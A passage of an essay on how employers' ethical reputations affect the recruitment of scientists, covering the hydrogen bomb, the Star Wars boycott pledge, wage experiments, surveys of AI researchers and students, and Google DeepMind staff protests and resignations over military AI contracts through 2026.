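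Bethe testified that there had been no delay. He said that until early 1951 more people would not have meant more progress, because nobody had a workable plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*, Bradbury said that Oppenheimer had neither hindered the programme nor recruited for it. The hearing board sided mostly with Teller. In the passages that Time's *THE ATOM* quotes, two of the board's three members found that Oppenheimer's views had "undoubtedly had an adverse effect on recruitment" and that opposition to the bomb had delayed a concerted effort. The third, Ward Evans, wrote that nothing in the testimony showed that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb's development.

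The board was probably right about recruitment, since Bradbury had made the same complaint at the time. Teller's claim of a four-year delay is much harder to believe. The Theoretical Division had shrunk from more than thirty scientists to eight by 1946, but most of those who left wanted to return to teaching and open research. If they had stayed, they would have been working on the wrong design. Bethe adds that the laboratory didn't have sufficiently advanced fission bombs until 1950 or 1951, or fast enough computers until about the same time.

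Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, calls the invention "largely accidental" and doubts that harder work would have brought it sooner. The laboratory happened to choose a test device that used radiation, and Ulam had been thinking about compression as a way to improve fission bombs. But someone still had to think of the invention, and if Feynman, Schwinger and Bethe had all been at Los Alamos in early 1950, one of them might have done so first, or at least found the errors in Teller's plan sooner.

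The refusals of 1950 could have delayed the idea by at most thirteen months, the time between Truman's announcement and the joint report, and may not have delayed it at all. The laboratory then tested a device in less than twenty months, even though Teller left in the autumn of 1951 after quarrelling with Bradbury over the schedule and the choice of managers. Teller had wanted to hold the test several months earlier, but Bethe thought an earlier test would probably have failed, because the designers found a serious fault in March 1952 and had to make major changes.

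Most of the remaining opposition among the scientists working with the government disappeared once the design looked practical. Oppenheimer told the hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The design also changed the moral argument, because if America could build the weapon, the Soviet Union probably could too. Bethe could no longer hope to prove it impossible. He still thought the bomb was a calamity, but believed that a country in such a race had to try to win it.

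Bethe also thought that the government could have won scientists over by first offering the Soviet Union an agreement not to build the hydrogen bomb. If Moscow had refused, he wrote, many American scientists would have joined the project enthusiastically. No one tested this, but it fits his own behaviour and that of the wartime recruits who had accepted the atomic bomb because they feared Germany.

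### The pledge against Star Wars

In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In 1985 Physics Today put its proposed research budget at $26 billion over five years. SDI's office for basic research at universities and small companies began recruiting academics that spring and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Officials called the response overwhelming, which helped provoke scientists who disagreed into organising a boycott.

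Faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote the pledge, combining petitions that had started on several campuses. According to the Online Ethics Center, they circulated it in physical science, computer science and engineering departments across the country. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They also argued that any researcher who took part would lend their university's name to the programme, whose backers wanted prestigious institutions involved to win more support in Congress.

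By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse missile defence work, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers counted majorities in 59 physics research departments. An October 1985 Christian Science Monitor article, quoted on the web page for UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), reported that nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments had signed. At Princeton, 42 of 56 physics faculty and senior researchers had signed by October 1985, according to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* on Papers Past.

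The signers objected partly on engineering grounds. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, called the scheme "hare-brained nonsense" that would cost a great deal and achieve nothing. Most physicists did not oppose weapons in general. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against the programme, paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents called the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54 percent to 29, but more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine and the Stealth bomber. They also favoured basic laboratory research on missile defence by 77 percent to 21. The boycott was therefore stricter than the views of most physicists, many of whom thought the research acceptable but deployment a mistake.

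Some scientists thought the programme was morally better than what it might replace. About 90, including Wheeler, joined a group that argued that a defence against nuclear attack made "good moral sense". Its acting chairman was Frederick Seitz. In 1950, he and eleven other physicists had called the hydrogen bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to promise not to use it first.

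### Who did the work instead

The programme's officials replied to the boycott that they had more applicants than they could fund. That doesn't settle whether the replacements were as good, since an inquiry is not a commitment and most of the 3,000 inquiries came before the pledge had spread. The signers were concentrated in the best departments, so the researchers who took the university money may well have been weaker on average. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, an employer could fill every post and still lose output because the replacements were weaker.

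But the programme did not depend much on the people who refused. Simon Worden, an air force officer and assistant to its director, told Physics Today that very little of its research was basic and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed the pledge. Government laboratories and military contractors did most of the work. Scientists at those laboratories organised their own protest, a letter asking Congress to limit the programme, but did not pledge to refuse its money. Many had no control over where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge might have meant resigning, while a professor with other grants could sign and give up very little.

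Money also drew some researchers to missile defence. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, funding for it was rising while funding for energy and environmental research was falling. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 1985 that he wasn't keen to fund outspoken critics of the department's aims, even for basic research.

The programme's real limits were technical and political. Its designers needed weapons and sensors that did not exist, and the Soviet Union could respond with decoys and more missiles. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that learning whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles would take at least another decade of research. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less money than Reagan requested, and the collapse of the Soviet Union removed its main purpose. In 1993 the Clinton administration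 renamed the programme's office and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles.

The physicists who signed the pledge may have contributed to the budget cuts by persuading Congress that the full shield would not work. They could have made that argument while taking the money, though turning it down probably made them more convincing.

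## Surveys and experiments on pay and conscience

Many of the physicists who boycotted missile defence had other grants, so their pledge is weak evidence of how much pay scientists would give up for ethical reasons. Economists have tried to measure this with experiments that offer people the same job at the same time and vary only what each person knows about the employer, or whether the work causes harm. This removes most of the rival explanations that complicate the historical cases, but the jobs are mostly short and routine, and the sums are small.

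### Wage demands online

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano 2016) reports two experiments on people who were applying for real work and did not know they were in a study. In the first, Burbano posed as a company offering a one-minute job interpreting images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. While applicants waited to hear whether they qualified, most read about the company's gifts to charity and the rest did not. They then marked which payments, from 0 to 30 cents, they would accept. The computer drew a payment at random and gave the job only to those who had said they would take that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating the pay they required.

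Among the 434 American workers she analysed, those who had not read about the charity wanted at least 15.8 cents on average. Those who had read about it wanted at least 14.0 cents, about 11 percent less, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Nearly all of the difference came from workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. Among workers who had not read about the charity, these top-rated workers asked for about 7 cents more than the others. Top-rated workers who had read about it gave up about 6 of those 7 cents.

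Burbano ran the second experiment on Elance, a site for freelancers, where a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs. About half of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, while the others bid $131, so the message seems to have lowered bids by 44 percent. A few very high bids explain part of that gap, which shrank to around $30 when Burbano left out the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between applicants. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may have affected bids too.

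These workers accepted less money, but not necessarily for moral reasons. On Mechanical Turk, those who took the charity programme as a sign that the company treated its workers well asked for less than those who did not. Burbano suspects that top-rated workers, who have a good reputation to protect, were looking for an employer who would deal with them fairly, which even a completely selfish person would want. Similarly, a researcher might prefer a laboratory known for keeping its public promises because she expects it to keep its promises to her.

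### Job advertisements

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry company and placed the same short job advertisement in 12 American cities. The company emailed the 1,103 people who replied, offering either $11 or $15 an hour. In some of the emails, it added four sentences explaining that it had charitable clients, for example in education for poor children, and charged them only what the work cost.

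| Hourly pay offered | Applied, without the extra sentences | Applied, with the extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised applications by about 24 percent, and the extra $4 an hour raised them by about 32 percent. By that measure, the charitable work was worth roughly $3 an hour to the company in recruiting. However, applying takes little effort, and some applicants might have turned the job down if a better-paid one had come along.

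The company hired 170 of the applicants at random and had them record details such as potholes and litter in street photographs. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that workers recruited with the charitable message took about 15 percent less time per photograph than those recruited without it and were about 4 percent more accurate. They also worked about 20 minutes less a day, apparently because they valued their free time more.

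A good cause can also help an employer by making its workers more productive. On alternate days, all the workers, however the company had recruited them, saw a notice that the day's work was for a charitable client. On those days they spent 24 percent less time on each photograph and wasted less time between photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy. A laboratory whose staff believe in its purpose might therefore get more work from them without hiring anyone better. However, Hedblom and colleagues mention another experiment, by List and Momeni, in which an employer's good works led some employees to misbehave.

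Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023), in *Polarizing Corporations*, studied more ordinary employers in an experiment with Brazil's largest job platform. Job seekers on average preferred companies with good environmental, social and governance practices, and this preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. Colonnelli and colleagues then combined these results with employment records in a model of the whole labour market. In the model, good practices made the market more efficient but widened the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

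### Extra pay for harmful work

Schneider and colleagues studied whether people refuse harmful employers, rather than whether they like generous ones, first using Swiss wage records from 2010 to 2016. They asked students and members of the public to rate how immoral various industries were. Tobacco, weapons and lending were among those rated badly. The researchers then compared the ratings with wages, adjusting for factors including workers' age, experience and managerial duties. Industries one standard deviation higher in perceived immorality paid 7 to 15 percent more, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. But these industries may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show, so the higher pay could have other causes.

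To isolate the role of morality, the researchers created a small labour market in a Zurich laboratory with 240 participants. Each participant first played a game in which lying paid but could cost another player money and reduce a donation to UNICEF for malaria treatment. About 27 percent lied for gain. The participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs advising a stranger on which of ten options to choose. In some groups, the job was to recommend a good option honestly. In the others, the job took the same effort but involved dishonestly recommending the only option that would cost the stranger money and take a malaria treatment away from a child.

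Almost everyone applied for the honest job. Participants who had told the truth in the first game applied for the dishonest job in 62 percent of rounds, compared with 91 percent for those who had lied. About a fifth of the truthful participants never applied for the dishonest job, although they could have asked for up to 50 Swiss francs (about $50) a round. Pay for the honest job settled near 2.90 francs. The dishonest job paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the gap grew over the rounds even though those who refused could see what the others were earning.

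As Sherwin Rosen's model predicts, the people who minded dishonest work least took it, and other people's reluctance raised the pay for it. The employers also failed to replace everyone who refused, filling an average of fewer than four dishonest jobs a round, compared with about six honest ones.

Some participants may have refused because fewer dishonest advisers meant less harm. Schneider and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which refusing could not prevent any harm, because the computer filled any vacancies. The job was to spread a false statement about gun violence and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Anyone who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to move less of the money, so a person who cared only about results had a good reason to apply. The more honest participants still tended not to apply.

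People who avoid a distrusted AI laboratory may likewise not be persuaded by the argument that someone worse will take the job. But the experiment gives some support to those who join to reduce harm. Workers in the harmful job chose to pay to limit the damage more often than workers in a matching beneficial job chose to pay to do extra good. Schneider and colleagues had not expected this. One explanation they suggest is that the harmful job paid more, so its workers could better afford to be generous.

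### Do the ablest people care more?

Several of these studies suggest that more capable workers respond more to an employer's ethics. Burbano's effect came mostly from top-rated workers, the message in Hedblom and colleagues' emails attracted faster and more accurate workers, and Colonnelli and colleagues found the strongest preference among the highly educated. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020) found in *The Sustainability Wage Gap* that companies in more environmentally sustainable industries paid about 9 percent less, which fits the idea that people accept lower pay to do work they approve of.

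If the same pattern holds among AI researchers, a distrusted laboratory would lose more than its number of refusals suggests, as in the earlier example where the refusers were the better researchers. But there are reasons to doubt that it does. Burbano found no clear difference by qualifications on Elance, where the sample was small. These experiments measured skill at simple tasks, such as working quickly and carefully with photographs of potholes, which is very different from inventing a new way to train a model. Education is also a poor guide to ability in a group where nearly everyone has an advanced degree.

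Able people may also accept lower pay for many reasons besides ethics. Burbano cites research by Sauermann and Roach, who found that better-qualified scientists would give up more pay for the right to publish their work. A laboratory that lets its researchers publish might therefore attract better people than a more admired laboratory that keeps its results secret.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

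The best-known example of a reputation hurting a technology company's recruitment is Facebook, now called Meta. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In May 2019 CNBC reported, citing former Facebook recruiters, that the share of new graduates of top American universities who accepted the company's full-time job offers had fallen from about 85 percent in the 2017–18 academic year to between 35 and 55 percent by December 2018. A Facebook spokesman told CNBC that the numbers were "totally wrong".

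If the recruiters' figures are right, hiring would take much more work. A company that wants 100 graduates has to make about 118 offers if 85 percent accept, but about 222 if 45 percent do. The extra offers would probably go to people it had ranked lower.

But Facebook did not publish its acceptance rates, and the recruiters had left the company, so outsiders cannot check either account. Even if the recruiters were right, the scandal may not have been the only cause. Facebook's share price fell sharply in the summer of 2018, which made its stock offers less attractive, and other companies were competing for the same graduates. Facebook still increased its total staff by 36 percent in the year to March 2019. Schneider and colleagues treat the case as anecdotal. They also mention that tobacco companies have warned shareholders that a bad image makes recruitment harder, which is more convincing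 because a company has little reason to invent such a problem.

### What AI researchers said in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had recently had papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, a few months after the CNBC report, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Respondents trusted Facebook the least of the American technology companies on the list to develop AI in the public interest, and had more confidence in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

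They were also wary of the military. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), those working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. The previous year, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's image-analysis work for the Pentagon. In the survey, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics software.

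Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers what they would do if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. In response, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out in public. These are stated preferences, which may differ from what people do when a real job is at stake. Threatening to resign is also much easier than resigning, which almost nobody at Los Alamos did over the bomb. The 17 percent who replied may have cared more about ethics than those who didn't.

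In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of AI professionals in American industry about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Most were positive or neutral, and they were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on others. This does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, since someone can accept Pentagon funding and still refuse to build weapons. Respondents to the Zhang survey also distinguished sharply between weapons and logistics.

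Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers answered them before ChatGPT existed, before some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, and before pay for leading AI researchers rose to its present level. The companies they trusted in 2019 and the people working in the field have both changed a great deal since then.

### Computer science students in 2026

A much newer survey suggests that people entering the field give ethics a low priority. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, questioned 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. They asked them to rank what mattered in their job search, with 1 as the most important and 7 as the least. Ethics came last of the six considerations that the survey named:

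| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

The low rank students gave ethics suggests that most of them would need only a modest rise in pay to choose the less ethical employer. But in the model of job choice set out earlier, even a small weight on ethics can decide between two offers that are otherwise alike.

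Respondents also said how they felt about five possible uses or effects of their work. Calling one a strong concern meant they would not apply to any company involved in it. The next table covers the final-year students and recent graduates, 73 to 80 of whom answered each question.

| Issue | Not a concern | Strong concern |
|---|---|---|
| Military use of their work | 48% | 13% |
| Exploitative working conditions | 17% | 16% |
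| Damage to the environment | 21% | 9% |
| Invasion of privacy | 22% | 22% |
| Harm to mental health | 26% | 23% |

Military use worried the students least. Some thought it was good, and one wrote that serving the country through work would be an honour. These students should not count as putting money before morality, because they may consider a military contractor legitimate. Among men, 58 percent were unconcerned about military use, compared with 30 percent of the other respondents.

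Zhang and colleagues asked established researchers about autonomous weapons, while Abdalla and colleagues asked students about military purposes in general, which could include software for payroll. These answers therefore don't show that the field has become more relaxed about weapons since 2019.

About 65 percent of all respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Meta had attracted the fewest, at 40 percent, but Apple was at 41 percent, so this is weak evidence that the old scandal still puts people off. Students who had applied to a company connected with something that worried them saw examples of the connection and then answered whether this changed their mind. Only 55 percent of them said they were now less likely to apply, and just 12 to 17 students answered the questions about each issue.

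The students often cited money or a lack of choice. Many of the Canadians said they were desperate for any job, while Americans more often mentioned pay and career prospects. One student wrote that applying to a company depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me", which describes a compensating pay difference. Others argued that someone else would do the work if they didn't. In Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, the more honest participants stayed away even though a computer would take their place. The argument may be more persuasive to students who have to pay rent than to laboratory participants who risk losing a few francs.

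Students may also go along with employers because they think few others object. Thirty percent said military use of their work was a concern or a strong concern, but respondents guessed that only 17 percent of the field felt that way. If concerned students knew how many others agreed with them, more of them might refuse to go along.

The sample is too small to represent computer science students in general. Abdalla and colleagues recruited through university departments, professors and online forums. People who fill in unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so the typical student may care even less. But the five issues did not include the danger that advanced AI might escape human control, which worries many people at the frontier laboratories. A student who doesn't mind military contracts might still refuse to work for a company that seemed careless about that risk.

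The larger problem in applying these results to competition between AI laboratories is that the students had few options. Many were looking for a first job when technology companies were hiring fewer beginners, and refusing one employer could have left them without a job. A star researcher usually has several good offers, so she can turn down a laboratory she distrusts and still do interesting, well-paid work. But refusing can also mean giving up much more money, because the companies that want her can offer far more than they would offer a student, as Meta did in 2025. A student and a star who both rank ethics fifth may therefore behave quite differently, and surveys of students can't show whether the star's extra freedom outweighs the extra money.

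## Google and military work, 2018 to 2026

Staff at Google have had to decide how to respond when their employer took on military work, while AI researchers in surveys can only say what they would do. The company gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and in 2026 it signed a much broader one although hundreds objected. Only a few people publicly resigned either time, and none of them seems to have left for a rival laboratory.

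### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used software to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2018) describes the contract as part of an effort by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to win government customers from Amazon and Microsoft. Early in 2018 employees began signing a letter to their executives, in which they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Common Dreams, 2018). More than 4,000 people eventually signed, and at least a dozen resigned (TechSpot counts at least 13).

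These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). One employee who resigned also complained about how managers had treated people's concerns, so some may have been reacting to a loss of trust in their bosses as well as to the drone work.

On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She also said the company would "not pursue similar DoD contracts", according to an email to the petition's signers described in Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google then published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon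 contract.

The protesters changed Google's policy but did not stop Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armies and intelligence agencies, took over the work in 2019, according to Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026), and the programme has grown a great deal since. If Google's engineers were better at image analysis than Palantir's, the Pentagon may have lost some capability for a while, but no public evidence shows how much.

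### Google's return to the Pentagon

Google still had some military customers. In November 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, said it had Pentagon contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and detecting deepfakes, and wanted more, though not for weapons. *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (Defense One, 2019) quotes him calling it "frustrating" that people thought Google opposed national security work. Two years later, *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) reported that the company was trying to get back into a large Pentagon project it had abandoned in 2018.

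Some of the strongest opposition came from DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 after promising that nobody would use the lab's AI for military purposes. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME. In February 2025 Google instead removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in an announcement that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, helped write. That December it began supplying its Gemini models to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The elected board of the Alphabet Workers Union said it was "deeply troubled" in the *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025).

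Next, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to support classified work for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused these terms. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. In AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), one organiser says that such work is hidden from outsiders, so Google could not make sure that nobody used its tools to profile people or target civilians. The signers also warned of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business, and role in the world", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

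Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On 1 May the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, listed Google among eight companies that would put AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* also listed SpaceX, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

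Google's contract with the Pentagon states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with lawful uses. He thought OpenAI had obtained somewhat better terms, although OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

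Walker defended the agreement in a memo to staff, writing that engagement with governments, "including on national security, will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to TechYes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. Google also told employees that it "proudly" works with the military. Many of the people who built the atomic bomb would have accepted Walker's argument, and some of Google's staff presumably do too. The signers mainly objected that Google could not check whether the military used its AI responsibly.

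### Why staff had less influence in 2026

In 2018 managers gave in to employee protests within a few months, but in 2026 they signed the deal on the day they received the employees' letter. One reason is that the company had less to fear from its employees. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers. She also said Google had learned from Maven and had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard about the deal because management never clearly announced it.

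OpenAI and xAI had signed before Google did, so an engineer who objected had fewer obvious places to go. When most large employers accept the same contract, the moral difference between them shrinks, and each has to offer an objector less extra pay.

Some staff tried to gain influence without leaving. In May 2026, DeepMind workers in Britain began trying to form the first union at a frontier laboratory, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Resignation counts exclude people who stay to fight a policy, who may care about it as much as those who leave.

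### Alex Turner's plan

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the agreement. He says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that he began in January, after federal agents shot two people dead in Minneapolis. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies, and he later widened his campaign to the Pentagon negotiations. His account is one-sided, and he warns that readers can't verify how he characterises people, but he had thought carefully about which resignations would hurt an AI company.

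Turner decided that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He believed that AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so Google might care about losing ten of the right people, or even one. He was thinking of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and DeepMind.

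Turner thought a larger group of senior people was less likely to succeed. He imagined Pichai offering a few of them retention bonuses of $15 million each, which Google can easily afford. If some accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could change anything, and the group would break up.

Turner collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. He also encouraged Dean to sign a brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon, and Dean did. Turner then took some holiday and wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, under which a review body would advise Google on its military contracts. Over lunch in March, he proposed that Dean head this body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed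 him to more junior colleagues, and he never got an assessment.

The campaign may still have had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered Maven, and the brief made them worry that the company might back out again. A workforce known for its scruples can therefore lose an employer business even if nobody leaves, though in this case the hesitation lasted only a few weeks.

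Turner left after Google signed the deal. He told readers that he had started thinking about leaving in February and would probably have stayed only a few more months without the deal. It therefore seems to have brought his departure forward, and counting it as one full resignation overstates Google's loss.

Dean left in August 2026 with three other leading researchers to found a start-up. According to an August update to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Pichai held several meetings to persuade them to stay, but they wanted the fun and freedom of a new company. Turner thought Dean's resignation could have stopped the Pentagon deal, but Dean left three months too late to affect it. Turner was pleased that Dean had kept to his pledge, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence that he left because of the deal.

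### Sofia Liguori and the others who left

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to save energy in electricity grids. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she describes DeepMind as "a dream company" with a reputation for serious research. DeepMind's good name helped recruit her, but when she joined she did not know about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google has said this work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks.

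Liguori learned more about Nimbus while she was on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. When she came back in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) quotes her as saying that she came to see her own project as "building the nice face of the devil". The Pentagon agreement finally made her decide to leave. She stopped work at the end of April 2026, used up her sick leave and holiday, and officially left on 20 October. Google's retention figures would therefore have counted her as an employee for almost six months after she stopped working.

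At least two others resigned over the agreement. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for AI in military and classified settings. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and principles, and that employees have ways to raise concerns.

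More staff may well have resigned on principle than have said so publicly. Google staff sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company, and Liguori broke it by speaking out. Breese reports that in November 2026 an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the agreement against people who left and criticised the company. Until then, anyone who had left on principle had a good reason to keep quiet about it.

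### How many left, and where they went

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. The 2026 letter had around 1,000 signatures by early May, according to the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | more than 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Signatures as a share of all staff | almost 5% | about 0.5% |
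| Publicly known resignations | about 13 | 4 named, and an unknown number of others |
| Signatures for each known resignation | about 300 | about 250 |
| Google's decision | did not renew | signed |

Three of the four named resignations came from DeepMind, which is much smaller than Alphabet as a whole and where the loss of a specialist matters more. Even so, three people are a tiny share of a laboratory with hundreds of research scientists. Across Alphabet, the four resignations amount to about one employee in 47,500, and if only 5 percent of staff leave in an ordinary year, the company already has to replace about 9,500 people. This company-wide comparison is misleading, though, because most Alphabet employees do not do AI research.

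The share of the workforce supporting the protest fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, but the number of signatures per known resignation hardly changed. That may be a coincidence, since the counts are so small. Still, in both years many people signed an objection and very few gave up their jobs over it. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, nearly a third of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over lethal autonomous weapons. The survey and the protests are not strictly comparable, because Google's staff could tell themselves that its contract was for general-purpose AI and not for such weapons. But the gap between what the researchers said and what Google's staff did is so wide that many of the people surveyed probably overestimated what they would do.

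Whether a rival gains a talent advantage also depends on where the leavers went. Turner wrote that he was unemployed, had not approached competing laboratories and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Liguori had come to think that the race to develop general-purpose AI was harmful in itself, so she is an unlikely recruit for another frontier laboratory. No rival has announced hiring Mayrhofer or Kirsch either. In the earlier example of two employers, everyone who refused to work for B went to A, but some of the people at Google with the strongest objections seem to have stopped working for frontier laboratories altogether.

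Other researchers did leave for rivals. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). OpenAI had also accepted a Pentagon agreement, so a wish to avoid military work would not explain Shazeer's choice. DeepMind also had problems unrelated to ethics, including late models and exhausted staff, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

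### Palantir and Anduril

Some companies present military work as a reason to join. Palantir, which took over Maven, has done this for years. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote in the prospectus for its 2020 share listing that its software helped target terrorists and keep soldiers safe, and that the company shared fewer and fewer of Silicon Valley's values. In 2025 it put up posters at American universities announcing a "moment of reckoning" for the West. Anduril, founded in 2017, makes drones and other autonomous weapons, and openly tells applicants that it builds weapons for the United States and its allies. Both companies have grown quickly and hired thousands of people.

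Recruits to defense companies such as Anduril may be just as moral as the people who left Google. Someone who thinks democracies need better weapons, and that engineers have a duty to provide them, may consider Anduril more legitimate than a company that sells advertising. The computer science students surveyed in 2026 were divided in the same way. Google's decision to leave Maven may therefore have put off some engineers who wanted to help the armed forces. Walker was evidently worried in 2019 that Google seemed unwilling to work with the military.

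Palantir has also lost employees. Karp told CNBC in March 2024 that some had left over his public support for Israel, and that he expected to lose more. Palantir's openness about its views probably discourages people who disagree from applying, so it has fewer of the disputes that Google has had. Google, by contrast, recruited people like Liguori with talk of benefiting humanity and changed its policy after they had joined.

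These companies attract recruits with money as well as patriotism. Palantir's share price more than quadrupled in 2024, which made its stock offers far more valuable. The Pentagon has also requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget, according to The Next Web, so an engineer who cares only about money has good reason to consider a defence company. To separate the two motives, we would need to know whether patriotic recruits accept lower pay than others, and neither company publishes that.

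Palantir and Anduril also don't compete with Google for all the same people. They mainly need software and hardware engineers, and generally build their products around AI models that other companies trained. A patriotic engineer who joins Anduril can replace someone who refuses to work on drones, but probably can't do Turner's research on the safety of frontier models.

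## OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, 2015 to 2025

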